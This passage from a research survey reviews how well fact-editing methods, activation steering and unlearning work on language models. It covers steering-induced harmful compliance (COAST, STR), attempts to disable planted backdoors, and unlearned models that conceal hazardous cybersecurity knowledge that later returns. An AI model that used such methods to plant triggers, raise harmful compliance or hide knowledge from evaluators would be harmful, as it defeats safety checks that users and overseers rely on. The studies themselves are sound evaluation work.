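The table shows how five editing methods performed on Llama 3 as Yang and colleagues replaced these choices one by one. GRACE and WISE store new facts in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
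| Model no longer sees the correct answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Another language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

ROME's score falls 42.9 points from the top row to the bottom, and 30.6 of those points are lost in the third and fifth rows, where the test stops giving away the answer's words and its length. The drops would be different sizes if the test conditions were changed in another order. Some of the last drop comes from edited models that give the right answer but keep generating text. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated the name over and over. Other continuations were wrong, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

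A deployed model would also need many edits over its lifetime. After 1,000 successive edits, average success on the realistic test was 9.3%, partly because later edits damaged earlier ones. Fine-tuning reached 40.5%, but it preserved only 0.4% to 20.4% of answers to unrelated questions, depending on the model. GRACE preserved all of those answers but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. Making the edits in larger batches improved MEMIT's results, but no editor reached 30% at any batch size Yang and colleagues tried.

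### Edits that ignore the word "not"

An edited model may answer correctly because the edit made a much cruder change than storing a new fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods from the ROME family on two models, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", to which "English" is now the wrong answer.

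On Llama 3 with facts from CounterFact, models edited by MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of normal prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. Liu and colleagues also edited in negated facts, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English. When they then asked what the correct answer was, the model gave the ruled-out one in 81.5% of cases. They conclude that the edits probably work by a shortcut that links "Darrieux" to "English" and ignores the words in between.

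ROME's design makes such a shortcut likely. It computes the key at the last token of the subject's name, which comes before "is" or "is not". The edit therefore has the same effect at that token in both cases, and only the later layers can account for the "not".

The failure was less complete than Liu and colleagues suggest, though. In one of the four datasets, Llama 3 gave the new answer to at most 8.2% of negated prompts, although the edits also worked less often there. Models may also handle negation badly without any editing. An unedited model that stores "French" for Darrieux might complete "is not" with "French" too, so the fairest comparison is with the same model before the edit.

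A second test does not use negation. Liu and colleagues gave the edited model a full statement, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked whether it was true. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 produced the new answers from CounterFact 93.4% of the time but accepted only 37.3% of the statements as true, fewer than the half that random guessing would accept. A doctor or a loan officer could not rely on an edited fact if the model completes a sentence with it and then rejects the same sentence.

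### What should follow from a changed fact

Testing whether a model has learned an edited fact requires knowing what follows from that fact, which is often unclear. The main example in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) is an edit to make a model treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. They could then both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. A benchmark can't grade the edited model's answer without choosing one of these possibilities, and philosophers have argued for decades about how to choose.

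Other edits have consequences that nobody could list. If a model is edited to say that the moon is made of cheese, it's unclear whether it should also say that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock. Even for ordinary facts, the right conclusion can depend on the probabilities the model already assigns to other claims. An edit saying that an animal has a backbone should change the probability the model assigns to the animal being venomous, but it's hard to say by how much.

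Hase and colleagues avoided the problem by building a test with known correct answers. They generated sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate the exact probability each related statement should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, so editing failed even where the correct consequences were well defined.

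The objection is strongest against benchmarks made of false statements. If a CounterFact edit places the Space Needle in Paris, it is unclear whether the Paris skyline or the history of Seattle should also change. The edited model has to make up the missing details. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Real updates usually have clearer consequences. If a footballer joins a new club, for example, the model should name his new manager but still give the same nationality.

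*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term *ripple effects* for these further changes, along with a benchmark called RippleEdits. It found that prominent editing methods often failed to carry an edit through to related facts. When Pohl and colleagues ran the benchmark on GPT-J and graded answers by searching the generated text, the unedited model scored 54.3%, higher than it did after editing with any of the four methods. This is presumably because many of the questions are about facts that an edit should not change.

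*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of change separately. Across five editors on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit did the most damage, making 71.2% of those facts wrong despite its protected sample. Ordinary locality tests miss this damage because they cover facts about other subjects, while RippleEdits covers facts close to the edited one.

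Part of the difficulty is geometric. Suppose an edit must leave a neighbouring key exactly as it was, and the update can stretch any key by at most a factor B. The update does nothing to the part of the edited key that lies along its neighbour, so only the perpendicular part can produce a change. If the two keys have an overlap of d, the largest possible change to the edited fact is

B‖k‖√(1 − d²).

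An overlap of 0.6 still allows 80% of the maximum, but an overlap of 0.95 allows only 31%, and 0.99 only 14%. For very close neighbours, the engineer has to either accept a weak edit or use a much larger update, which is likely to disturb something else.

Huang and colleagues' own editor, JNO, computes the new values for a fact and its neighbours together, making smaller changes where a protected neighbour is close. It then checks whether these values would produce the right answers, and rejects the edit if they wouldn't. On RippleEdits it improved both propagation and preservation measures by at least 7%, a modest gain from a low base. Rejecting bad edits is still a useful idea for high-stakes work, because an engineer who knows that an edit would fail can do something else.

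### Updating medical knowledge

Medicine is a natural use for fact editing because new trials regularly overturn old advice. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited three models to correct their wrong answers to medical exam questions. They then tested each model on the same questions, on questions that applied the knowledge to a new clinical scenario, and on questions it had previously answered correctly.

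Nearly all the methods corrected fewer than half of the original errors. AlphaEdit had one of the best overall records. On one set of questions with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, it corrected 43.9% of the errors, answered 31.2% of the new scenarios, and kept 86.7% of the answers that had been right. ROME kept only 61.6%, so using it to correct one medical fact could make the model fail more than a third of the sampled questions it had previously answered correctly.

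Chen and colleagues got better results when they had the model write an explanation from a textbook passage and used that as the target of the edit, instead of the bare answer. This raised performance by an average of 6.3% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Accumulated edits remained a serious problem for older methods. After 50 edits with MEMIT, Llama 3.1's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 77.9% to zero, and some of its output was random punctuation. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, it still scored 76.5%. But even AlphaEdit reduced scores on outside medical questions, by 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and 28.3% on Qwen2.5.

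*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. It contains 6,196 updates, each comparing two treatments, from cancer trials published between 1960 and 2026. One is that the drug combination FULV is inferior to another, IFL, for patients with colon cancer who have already had their main treatment. The model has to recall this, recognise it when reworded and reverse it (IFL is superior to FULV). It also has to compare the treatments in an open answer, and recommend one without being asked to compare them. The study tested 12 ways of updating five models with 283 findings from 2025 onwards, applied in weekly batches.

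The table shows the average change across models from their scores before the updates, in percentage points. MEMOIR is an editor that adds a memory to the model. Continual training here means further training on each batch, with measures to limit forgetting.

| Task | MEMOIR | Continual training |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the update | +60 | +49 |
| Recognise it when reworded | +51 | +36 |
| Reverse the comparison | +14 | +19 |
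| Compare in an open answer | −1 | about 0 |
| Recommend a treatment | −2 | about 0 |

MEMOIR did well on reworded questions and left nearby medical facts largely unchanged. GRACE gained 46 points on recall but only 0.5 when the questions were reworded. MEMIT gained 21 points on recall, and AlphaEdit ended up 9 points below the unedited models. AlphaEdit did much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because there were nearly three times as many updates. No method produced a meaningful gain on the last two tasks, which are the closest to what an oncologist would ask.

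When Thede and colleagues put the correct evidence in the prompt, the models improved by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, so the tasks themselves were not too hard. The models could use the finding when they read it, but not after an editor had written it into them. The same gap appeared with general facts from Wikidata, where MEMOIR gained 52.2 points on recall and 38.1 on rewording but lost 0.8 on questions that needed several steps.

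This result favours looking up evidence over editing weights, provided the system can find the right evidence. In the MedKIT experiments, a standard search ranked the right evidence in the top three results only about 40% of the time, and recall rose by 11 points. *MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows why medical searches go wrong. When asked which drug interacts with clofedanol, an earlier system retrieved an entry about camostat, because the questions about the two drugs are almost identical apart from the drug's name. In large batches, 51% of entries had an overlap above 0.6 with at least one other entry.

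Those overlaps are between the search system's representations, not a language model's internal keys, but facts that look so alike could easily cause trouble in both. Xia and colleagues trained a matching system that represents questions and stored facts in the same way and ignores the answer when matching them. It outperformed earlier editors on reliability, generality and locality, though weight editors had also looked good on those measures.

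### Newer editors and the tests they face

Several recent editing methods are designed to avoid the damage that builds up over many edits. One of them, *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), replaces an MLP block's dense activations with sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. It identifies the features that contributed most to the old answer and adjusts only what they add to the output, leaving the original weights unchanged. For each new question, SCAN compares the question's active features with those saved for each edit, and applies an edit only if enough of them match. For example, if the question and the edit each have ten features and share eight, they have 12 distinct features between them, so the match is 8/12, or 67%.

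After 1,000 successive edits, SCAN scored close to 100% on reliability, generality and locality. After 3,000, models edited with SCAN kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests, while models edited by other methods deteriorated and eventually broke down. This addresses one of the main failures that Yang and colleagues found. But GRACE also activates its edits by matching, and it seemed to work very well until it was tested with instructions in front of the question. SCAN's matching may well be more robust, since it compares the features behind an answer, but researchers would need to test it on QAEdit's free-form answers and MedKIT's treatment recommendations to find out.

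The editing methods with the best results in 2026 address different weaknesses. MEMOIR improved on rewording, JNO on neighbouring facts and SCAN on long sequences of edits. None has been shown to make a model reason reliably from an edited fact. Nearly all the tests also used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models might make better use of an edited fact, but an edit can also go wrong in more ways in them, and a hospital could not assume either outcome without testing its own model.

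## Benchmark tests of steering a model's activations

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it avoids the damage that builds up over repeated fact edits. It also suits broad behaviours, such as brevity or caution, that don't depend on a single stored fact. But a steering vector that works on average can shift many individual answers in the wrong direction, and it usually changes other behaviours too.

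### Building and applying a steering vector

Most steering vectors come from pairs of contrasting prompts. In an example from Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the behaviour is a preference for small immediate rewards. The model reads a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, with an answer already filled in. Braun recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13 of 32, once with the impatient answer and once with the patient one, and subtracted the second from the first. The average of this difference over 250 questions is the steering vector s. To steer the model on new questions, the operator changes each activation a at that layer to

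a + λs,

where λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes towards patience.

The same vector can be used in other ways. Suppose activations have an average component along the vector's direction of 5 when the answer is impatient and 3 when it is patient, so the vector has a length of 2. The table shows what each operation does to the two averages.

| Operation | Patient average (3) becomes | Impatient average (5) becomes |
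|---|---|---|
| Add the vector once | 5 | 7 |
| Subtract it once | 1 | 3 |
| Ablate (remove the component) | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp to the midpoint | 4 | 4 |

Adding the vector turns a typical patient activation into a typical impatient one. It also pushes activations that were already impatient up to 7, a level the model may rarely compute on its own. Ablation sets every activation to zero along this direction, which is below the patient average, so later layers might treat every input as extremely patient. Clamping every activation to the midpoint avoids this and is a natural choice for attributes such as an applicant's gender, but the engineer has to estimate the midpoint as well as the direction.

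An operator can also use a direction from a sparse autoencoder, which has one for each feature. Adding a feature's direction should strengthen the concept the feature represents, but it may also change other features. The thesis describes SAE-Targeted Steering, a method intended to prevent this. Its designers apply many vectors, record how each one changes all the features, and fit a linear model to the results. They then use the model to design a vector that increases the desired feature and changes the others as little as possible.

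### Reversals behind a positive average

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors made from contrasting prompts on the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes. For each question, they measured how much steering increased the difference between the model's raw score for the target answer and its score for the other answer.

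On average, the steering vector pushed answers towards the target, but for about a third of the questions it pushed them away. This share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

A reversal doesn't necessarily change the answer. If the gap falls from 4 to 3.9, the model still picks the same option, so these figures don't measure how many decisions steering would make worse. They are still a bad sign for high-stakes use. If a lender steered a model towards caution, the model could become more cautious on average but less cautious with a third of applicants, and the lender couldn't tell from the average which applicants those were.

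Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors in seven ways, varying whether the prompts included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The seven versions performed about equally well, even though two vectors for the same behaviour could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This is evidence against the idea that each behaviour has a single correct direction.

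How well steering works depends more on the behaviour than on the prompts. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan and colleagues had earlier found that behaviours hard to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be hard to steer in a Qwen model. Some of the unreliability came from a preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Vectors also had weaker effects when the prompt contained extra instructions. They carried over best when an operator would need them least, because the model already showed the behaviour without steering.

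### Predicting which behaviours will steer well

An engineer can get some warning before steering anything, because two properties of the training activations predict success.

One is *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences it averages. Suppose two question pairs give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it poorly describes what distinguishes the answers to either question.

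The other is how well the vector's direction separates the two kinds of activation. Braun measured this with the *discriminability index*,

d′ = (difference between the two means) / (typical spread within each group).

With means of 5 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. If both groups follow bell curves, a cut-off at the midpoint misclassifies about 2% of activations. With the same means and a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the error rate is 31%. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of both measures were associated with larger average effects and fewer reversals.

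For steering to work well, the two groups of activations have to be separated along the steering vector. As the thesis illustrates, two groups can overlap heavily along the line between their means and still be easy to tell apart in another direction. High probe accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a behaviour will steer well.

These diagnostics are useful, but they rank behaviours without giving a threshold above which steering is reliable enough for a given job. The evidence also comes from one fairly old model and from questions with two fixed answers. Braun and colleagues expect the results to carry over to similar steering methods, but are unsure about more flexible ones that do more than add a constant vector.

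### Side effects across 67 behaviours

A steering vector can reliably change its target behaviour and still be unsafe because of its side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects among 67 behaviours in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The behaviours included empathy, humour, concise answers and refusal of borderline requests. For each model, between 47 and 52 vectors reliably changed their target. The researchers applied these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a separate language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the score of one against the steering strength of the other. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

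Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but the largest exceeded one point. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so merely disturbing the activations doesn't explain the results.

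Many of the side effects followed one pattern, which accounted for about 64% of the variance. Some vectors made the models show more initiative and give more examples and explanation, while others made them terse. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers, for instance, lowered initiative by 0.90 points and the use of examples by 0.92. An engineer who steers a model towards shorter replies will therefore probably lose other things as well. But roughly half of the significant effects came mostly from something else, and the behaviours with the most side effects differed between models, so a list of side effects from one model is a poor guide to another.

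The scores depend heavily on the judgement of the language model that assigned them. A second model, from a different family, ranked a subset of the answers almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). Agreement was much weaker when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, and only four behaviours reached the level the team had set as a pass. The finding that side effects are common probably holds, but the size of any particular side effect is less certain.

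### Why cosine similarity is a poor safety check

Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. This similarity is commonly used to check for side effects, on the assumption that a low value means the vector will leave the model's refusals intact. Across all behaviours, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. The best version also differed between models, so an engineer would have to measure the side effects first to know which version to use.

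Side effects often differ depending on which behaviour the operator steers. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, so any forecast based on it alone must predict the same effect both ways, and one of the two predictions for each of these pairs will have the wrong sign.

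Such asymmetry is possible because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction along which a probe detects it, as Yao, Li and Liu's work on reading and pushing suggests. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and for disclosing uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Probes score thoroughness as the first coordinate minus the second, and disclosure as their sum. Adding (1, 0) raises both scores by 1, while adding (0, 1) raises disclosure by 1 and lowers thoroughness by 1. The steering vectors' cosine similarity is zero, which wrongly suggests that neither behaviour affects the other.

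Opposite signs account for only a small part of the failure, though. If 26% of the pairs have them, a symmetric measure must get the sign wrong for only one of the two effects in each of those pairs, so it could still be right for 87% of all effects. Cosine similarity explains so little mainly because it only roughly predicts what later layers will do with a vector.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

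Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, without steering, and trained a linear probe r for each behaviour at a layer four or five layers after the point of steering. From the same answers they fitted a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

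(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ.

The method carries the steering vector vᵢ forward to the later layer and calculates how much the probe for j would respond. Swapping i and j gives a different calculation, so the two forecasts can have opposite signs. The method also works for behaviours that have a probe but no reliable steering vector.

To test the forecast, the researchers flagged the 10% of pairs with the largest forecast effects. The forecast correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behaviour in 68%, 78% and 71% of the flagged cases across the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The method used no steered answers, and it needed about a hundredth as many answers as measuring every side effect.

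On this test, however, the forecast had no clear advantage over plain cosine similarity, which was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of the cases it flagged. The differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast was better at ranking side effects from most negative to most positive. Its rank correlation with the measured effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

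The forecast also missed most of the largest side effects. The tenth it flagged contained only 18% to 23% of them. Listing the behaviours that other vectors had changed the most was a better way to find large effects, but it requires having already steered the model and measured the results. An engineer could reasonably use the forecast to decide what to test first, but not to rule out tests.

### Choosing a less disruptive edit

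Rather than predict the damage, other researchers have tried to reduce it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat steering as a problem of finding the smallest harmful change. The operator fixes how closely the edited activation must align with the steering direction and keeps its length constant. Many activations meet both conditions, and the method, COAST, searches for the one that minimises

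(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

Here h is the original activation, x is the edited one, and Σ measures how much activations vary in each direction on ordinary text. Changes in directions with more variation count more, because more of the model's features are likely to depend on those directions.

For example, an operator might want to steer the activation (0, 0.6, 0.8) along its first number, raising that number to 0.6. A simple rotation called Slerp would give (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), shrinking the other two numbers in proportion. If damage is measured by squared changes, with the third number weighted nine times as heavily as the second, COAST would give roughly (0.6, 0.33, 0.73), which changes the third number less and the second more. The weighted damage to those two numbers would be 0.119, compared with 0.245 for Slerp, with the same amount of steering.

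Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests, then measuring the steered models' accuracy on six short tests of knowledge and reasoning. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain vector addition. But COAST barely improved on Slerp, which also keeps the activation's length fixed. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods differed on any model by at most about a third of a percentage point in accuracy and about two points in steering success. Most of the benefit over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed.

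The researchers also found that accuracy was lower when their damage measure was higher, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on every test. These correlations are weaker evidence for the measure than they seem, because the researchers varied the steering strength. Stronger steering changes activations more and hurts accuracy more, so almost any measure of the size of the change would have correlated strongly with accuracy. It is also unclear whether edits should avoid directions with a lot of variation. MANCE, the erasure method designed to keep representations looking natural, favours movement along the directions in which nearby representations vary most. The two methods measure variation differently, but they are based on opposite intuitions about which edits are safe.

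### Replacing the layer that receives the edit

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, change the model so that it tolerates steering better. They replace the MLP block at one layer with a *transcoder*, a much wider network that imitates the block but activates only a few of its units at a time. During training, they steer the transcoder and reward a stronger target behaviour, unchanged answers to protected requests, and unchanged answers when steering is off. They then freeze the transcoder, and an engineer can fit an ordinary steering vector to its units.

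Their target behaviour was *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction or modification, and the side effect they wanted to prevent was compliance with harmful requests. They trained the protection on one collection of harmful requests and tested it on 1,073 requests from three others. The table shows results for vectors optimised only for corrigibility. The corrigibility score is the average probability that the model assigns to the corrigible one of two answers.

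| Model and measure | No steering | Steering the original model | Steering with STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, harmful compliance | 11.4% | 42.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, corrigibility | 77.1% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance | 17.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, corrigibility | 76.7% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, harmful compliance | 10.9% | 35.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, corrigibility | 73.2% | 82.0% | 84.1% |

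Steering the original Gemma-3-4B raised corrigibility, the target, by less than three percentage points, but it had the alarming side effect of raising harmful compliance by 31 points. A developer who measured only corrigibility would have seen a modest success. STR removed about nine tenths of the added compliance when tested on requests from sources that it hadn't trained on.

On Gemma-3-4B, though, more than half of the gain in corrigibility came from installing the transcoder, which raised the score to 78.5% by itself. Steering then added about one more point. Yu and colleagues also compared the methods at only one strength, so weaker steering of the original model might have been a better alternative than the table suggests. On Llama, STR made no clear difference when combined with another steering method that already included some protection against harmful compliance.

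The bigger limitation is that the engineer has to name the behaviour to protect. The three test collections were new, but they too consisted of harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that STR would protect empathy, thoroughness or the other behaviours that Ong and colleagues found steering could change. Yu and colleagues have shown that training can remove a side effect the engineer already knows about, but the engineer still has to find any others.

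### One vector with four effects

Everything so far assumes that a stronger push along a direction produces more of the same behaviour. Hewitt (2026) gives a counterexample in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using optimisation to find a single vector that steers a language model towards different tasks at different strengths. At each of four strengths, the model does one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, but not the other three.

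In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but adding both steers it towards an unrelated third task. These vectors violate two predictions of the linear representation hypothesis: that scaling a vector changes a concept's intensity, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

One could object that the vectors are unnatural because an optimiser searched a space with thousands of dimensions to find these odd properties, and that the average difference between contrasting prompts might never behave this way. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in such a space are strange too, and sees no reason to consider them, or directions from sparse autoencoders, more natural. Vectors trained by optimisation also tend to steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Anyone who thinks naturalness matters would need to define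 it and show that the definition rules out the counterexamples, which Hewitt accepts may be possible.

The reply is a fair argument against relying on the hypothesis, but the counterexamples don't show how often ordinary vectors behave irregularly. Ong and colleagues' data provide some evidence. When they checked whether a straight line adequately described the effect of increasing strength, it failed for 12% to 23% of the groups of answers they tested, against the 5% expected by chance, and the curvature was usually slight. Vectors from contrasting prompts therefore seem to behave fairly regularly over moderate strengths, but Hewitt's results are a good reason not to assume the same outside the tested range. An engineer who has tested a vector at one strength should test it again before increasing the strength, and should test two vectors together before deploying them together.

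### Backdoors and written answers

Steering would be especially valuable if it could disable hidden harmful behaviour. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking the models. A direction derived from the trigger itself worked better, but someone worried about a hidden backdoor wouldn't know its trigger.

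Here too, a direction that was good for detecting something was a poor choice for changing it. The tests covered fairly small models, so larger ones might respond differently. But someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't currently count on steering to make it safe.

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still choose the right letter when its prose has become repetitive or incoherent. Fact-editing tests that supplied the right answer's words and length similarly hid failures that a user would have seen. All of Braun's results come from multiple-choice questions, as do STR's corrigibility scores and most of COAST's accuracy tests. Ong and colleagues scored written answers, and so did Yu and colleagues when they measured harmful compliance. These results are less exposed to the problem,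 but they depend on another language model to judge the writing correctly.

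## Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Steering doesn't change the weights, so all the model's knowledge is still there when the operator turns the steering vector off. A company with a legal duty to delete someone's records, or a developer who wants to remove knowledge of growing pathogens from a model before publishing it, has to change the weights. If the change works, the model will start getting questions on the subject wrong, but the same would happen if the change only kept the knowledge out of the answers and left it in the weights.

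Hiding knowledge without deleting it is enough for some uses, such as a homework helper that must never discuss cannabis. Hidden knowledge becomes a problem when the law requires deletion, when strangers can download the model and change it, or when the developer plans to keep training it.

### Telling deletion from suppression

A model that has really lost a fact should fail however the question is asked. If it can't write the name of a novel's author but picks it from four options much more than a quarter of the time, some of the knowledge has survived.

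A *relearning test* measures how many of the erased answers a model gives again after further training that didn't include them. Any answers that return were probably in the weights all along, since the model can't have learned them from that training. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran such a test in 2024 and found that accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) similarly describes how models can pass a standard forgetting test and still recover the erased knowledge.

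The inference isn't certain, because a model can sometimes work out an answer from related material. The ideal control is a model that never saw the unwanted documents and then gets the same further training, but this is usually too expensive. If the answers return, the edit probably hadn't removed them. The test is weaker evidence of success, because a different test might bring back answers that this one didn't.

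Researchers can also examine the edited model's internals. Kodama and colleagues did this in networks small enough to interpret and found that two of the three unlearning methods had barely changed the weights. Until recently, nobody could examine a full-sized language model in comparable detail.

### Evidence from individual neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic.

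The usual test for unlearned models is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The model picks A, B, C or D, and a score near 25% suggests it is guessing. Some of the unlearned models scored about 25%. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

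This evidence alone could overstate how much knowledge remains. A model with no knowledge of a subject can still pick the right answer to a technical question if it looks more plausible than the wrong ones, and the questions the model once answered correctly probably include some easy ones. The conclusion that knowledge remains therefore depends heavily on the evidence from inside the models.

Each neuron in an MLP block adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap could therefore compare each neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original to see what the training had changed and what the neuron now contributed to the output. They found that in some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's internal computation. In others, the right answer seems to form partway through the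 layers, and something near the output then suppresses it. Gradient ascent, one of the methods that left the small readable networks nearly unchanged, worked in this second way.

The unlearning methods that scored best on the standard multiple-choice test worked like a backdoor, so a developer who chose a method by that score would have been selecting for how well it hid knowledge.

Deleting knowledge looks harder than concealing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 reports that the number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of their 18 test facts. Those neurons also have other functions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both when the model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is asked about John the Ripper, a password-cracking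 program. An engineer who removed that neuron to delete hacking knowledge would also be editing the model's knowledge of the Bible.

A model that loses a fact may also give a wrong answer in its place. When the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. In a medical model, such a plausible error could do more harm than the fact the edit was meant to remove.

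### Cutting a concept out of the weights

If most methods only hide knowledge, the natural response is to find and edit the weights that store it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) proposed PISCES, a method that does this for whole concepts, such as Harry Potter, golf or uranium.

PISCES edits the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split each vector into features, then selects features that raise or lower the probability of words connected with the concept being removed. A person checks the resulting list. PISCES edits only the vectors in which a listed feature is strong, because splitting and rebuilding a vector introduces a small error.

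Suppose one neuron's vector is 3 parts wizardry, 2 parts boarding school and 1 part grammar, and the strongest wizardry value in any vector at that layer is 4. If the engineer sets the threshold at half the maximum, or 2, this vector's wizardry value is above it. PISCES therefore replaces the 3 with a negative number, say −8, and leaves the other two parts unchanged. It then writes the new vector permanently into the model.

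Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on 11 concepts in two models, using 50 open-ended questions per concept. The table shows the Llama 3.1 results as percentages of the unedited model's scores. RMU is a widely used unlearning method that trains a model until its representations of the unwanted text resemble random vectors. ELM trains a small add-on to the weights, and MEMIT edits facts.

| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Coherence | Erased concept after relearning |
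|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 88.5% | 100.8% |
| ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 103.1% |
| RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 93.2% |
| PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.4% |

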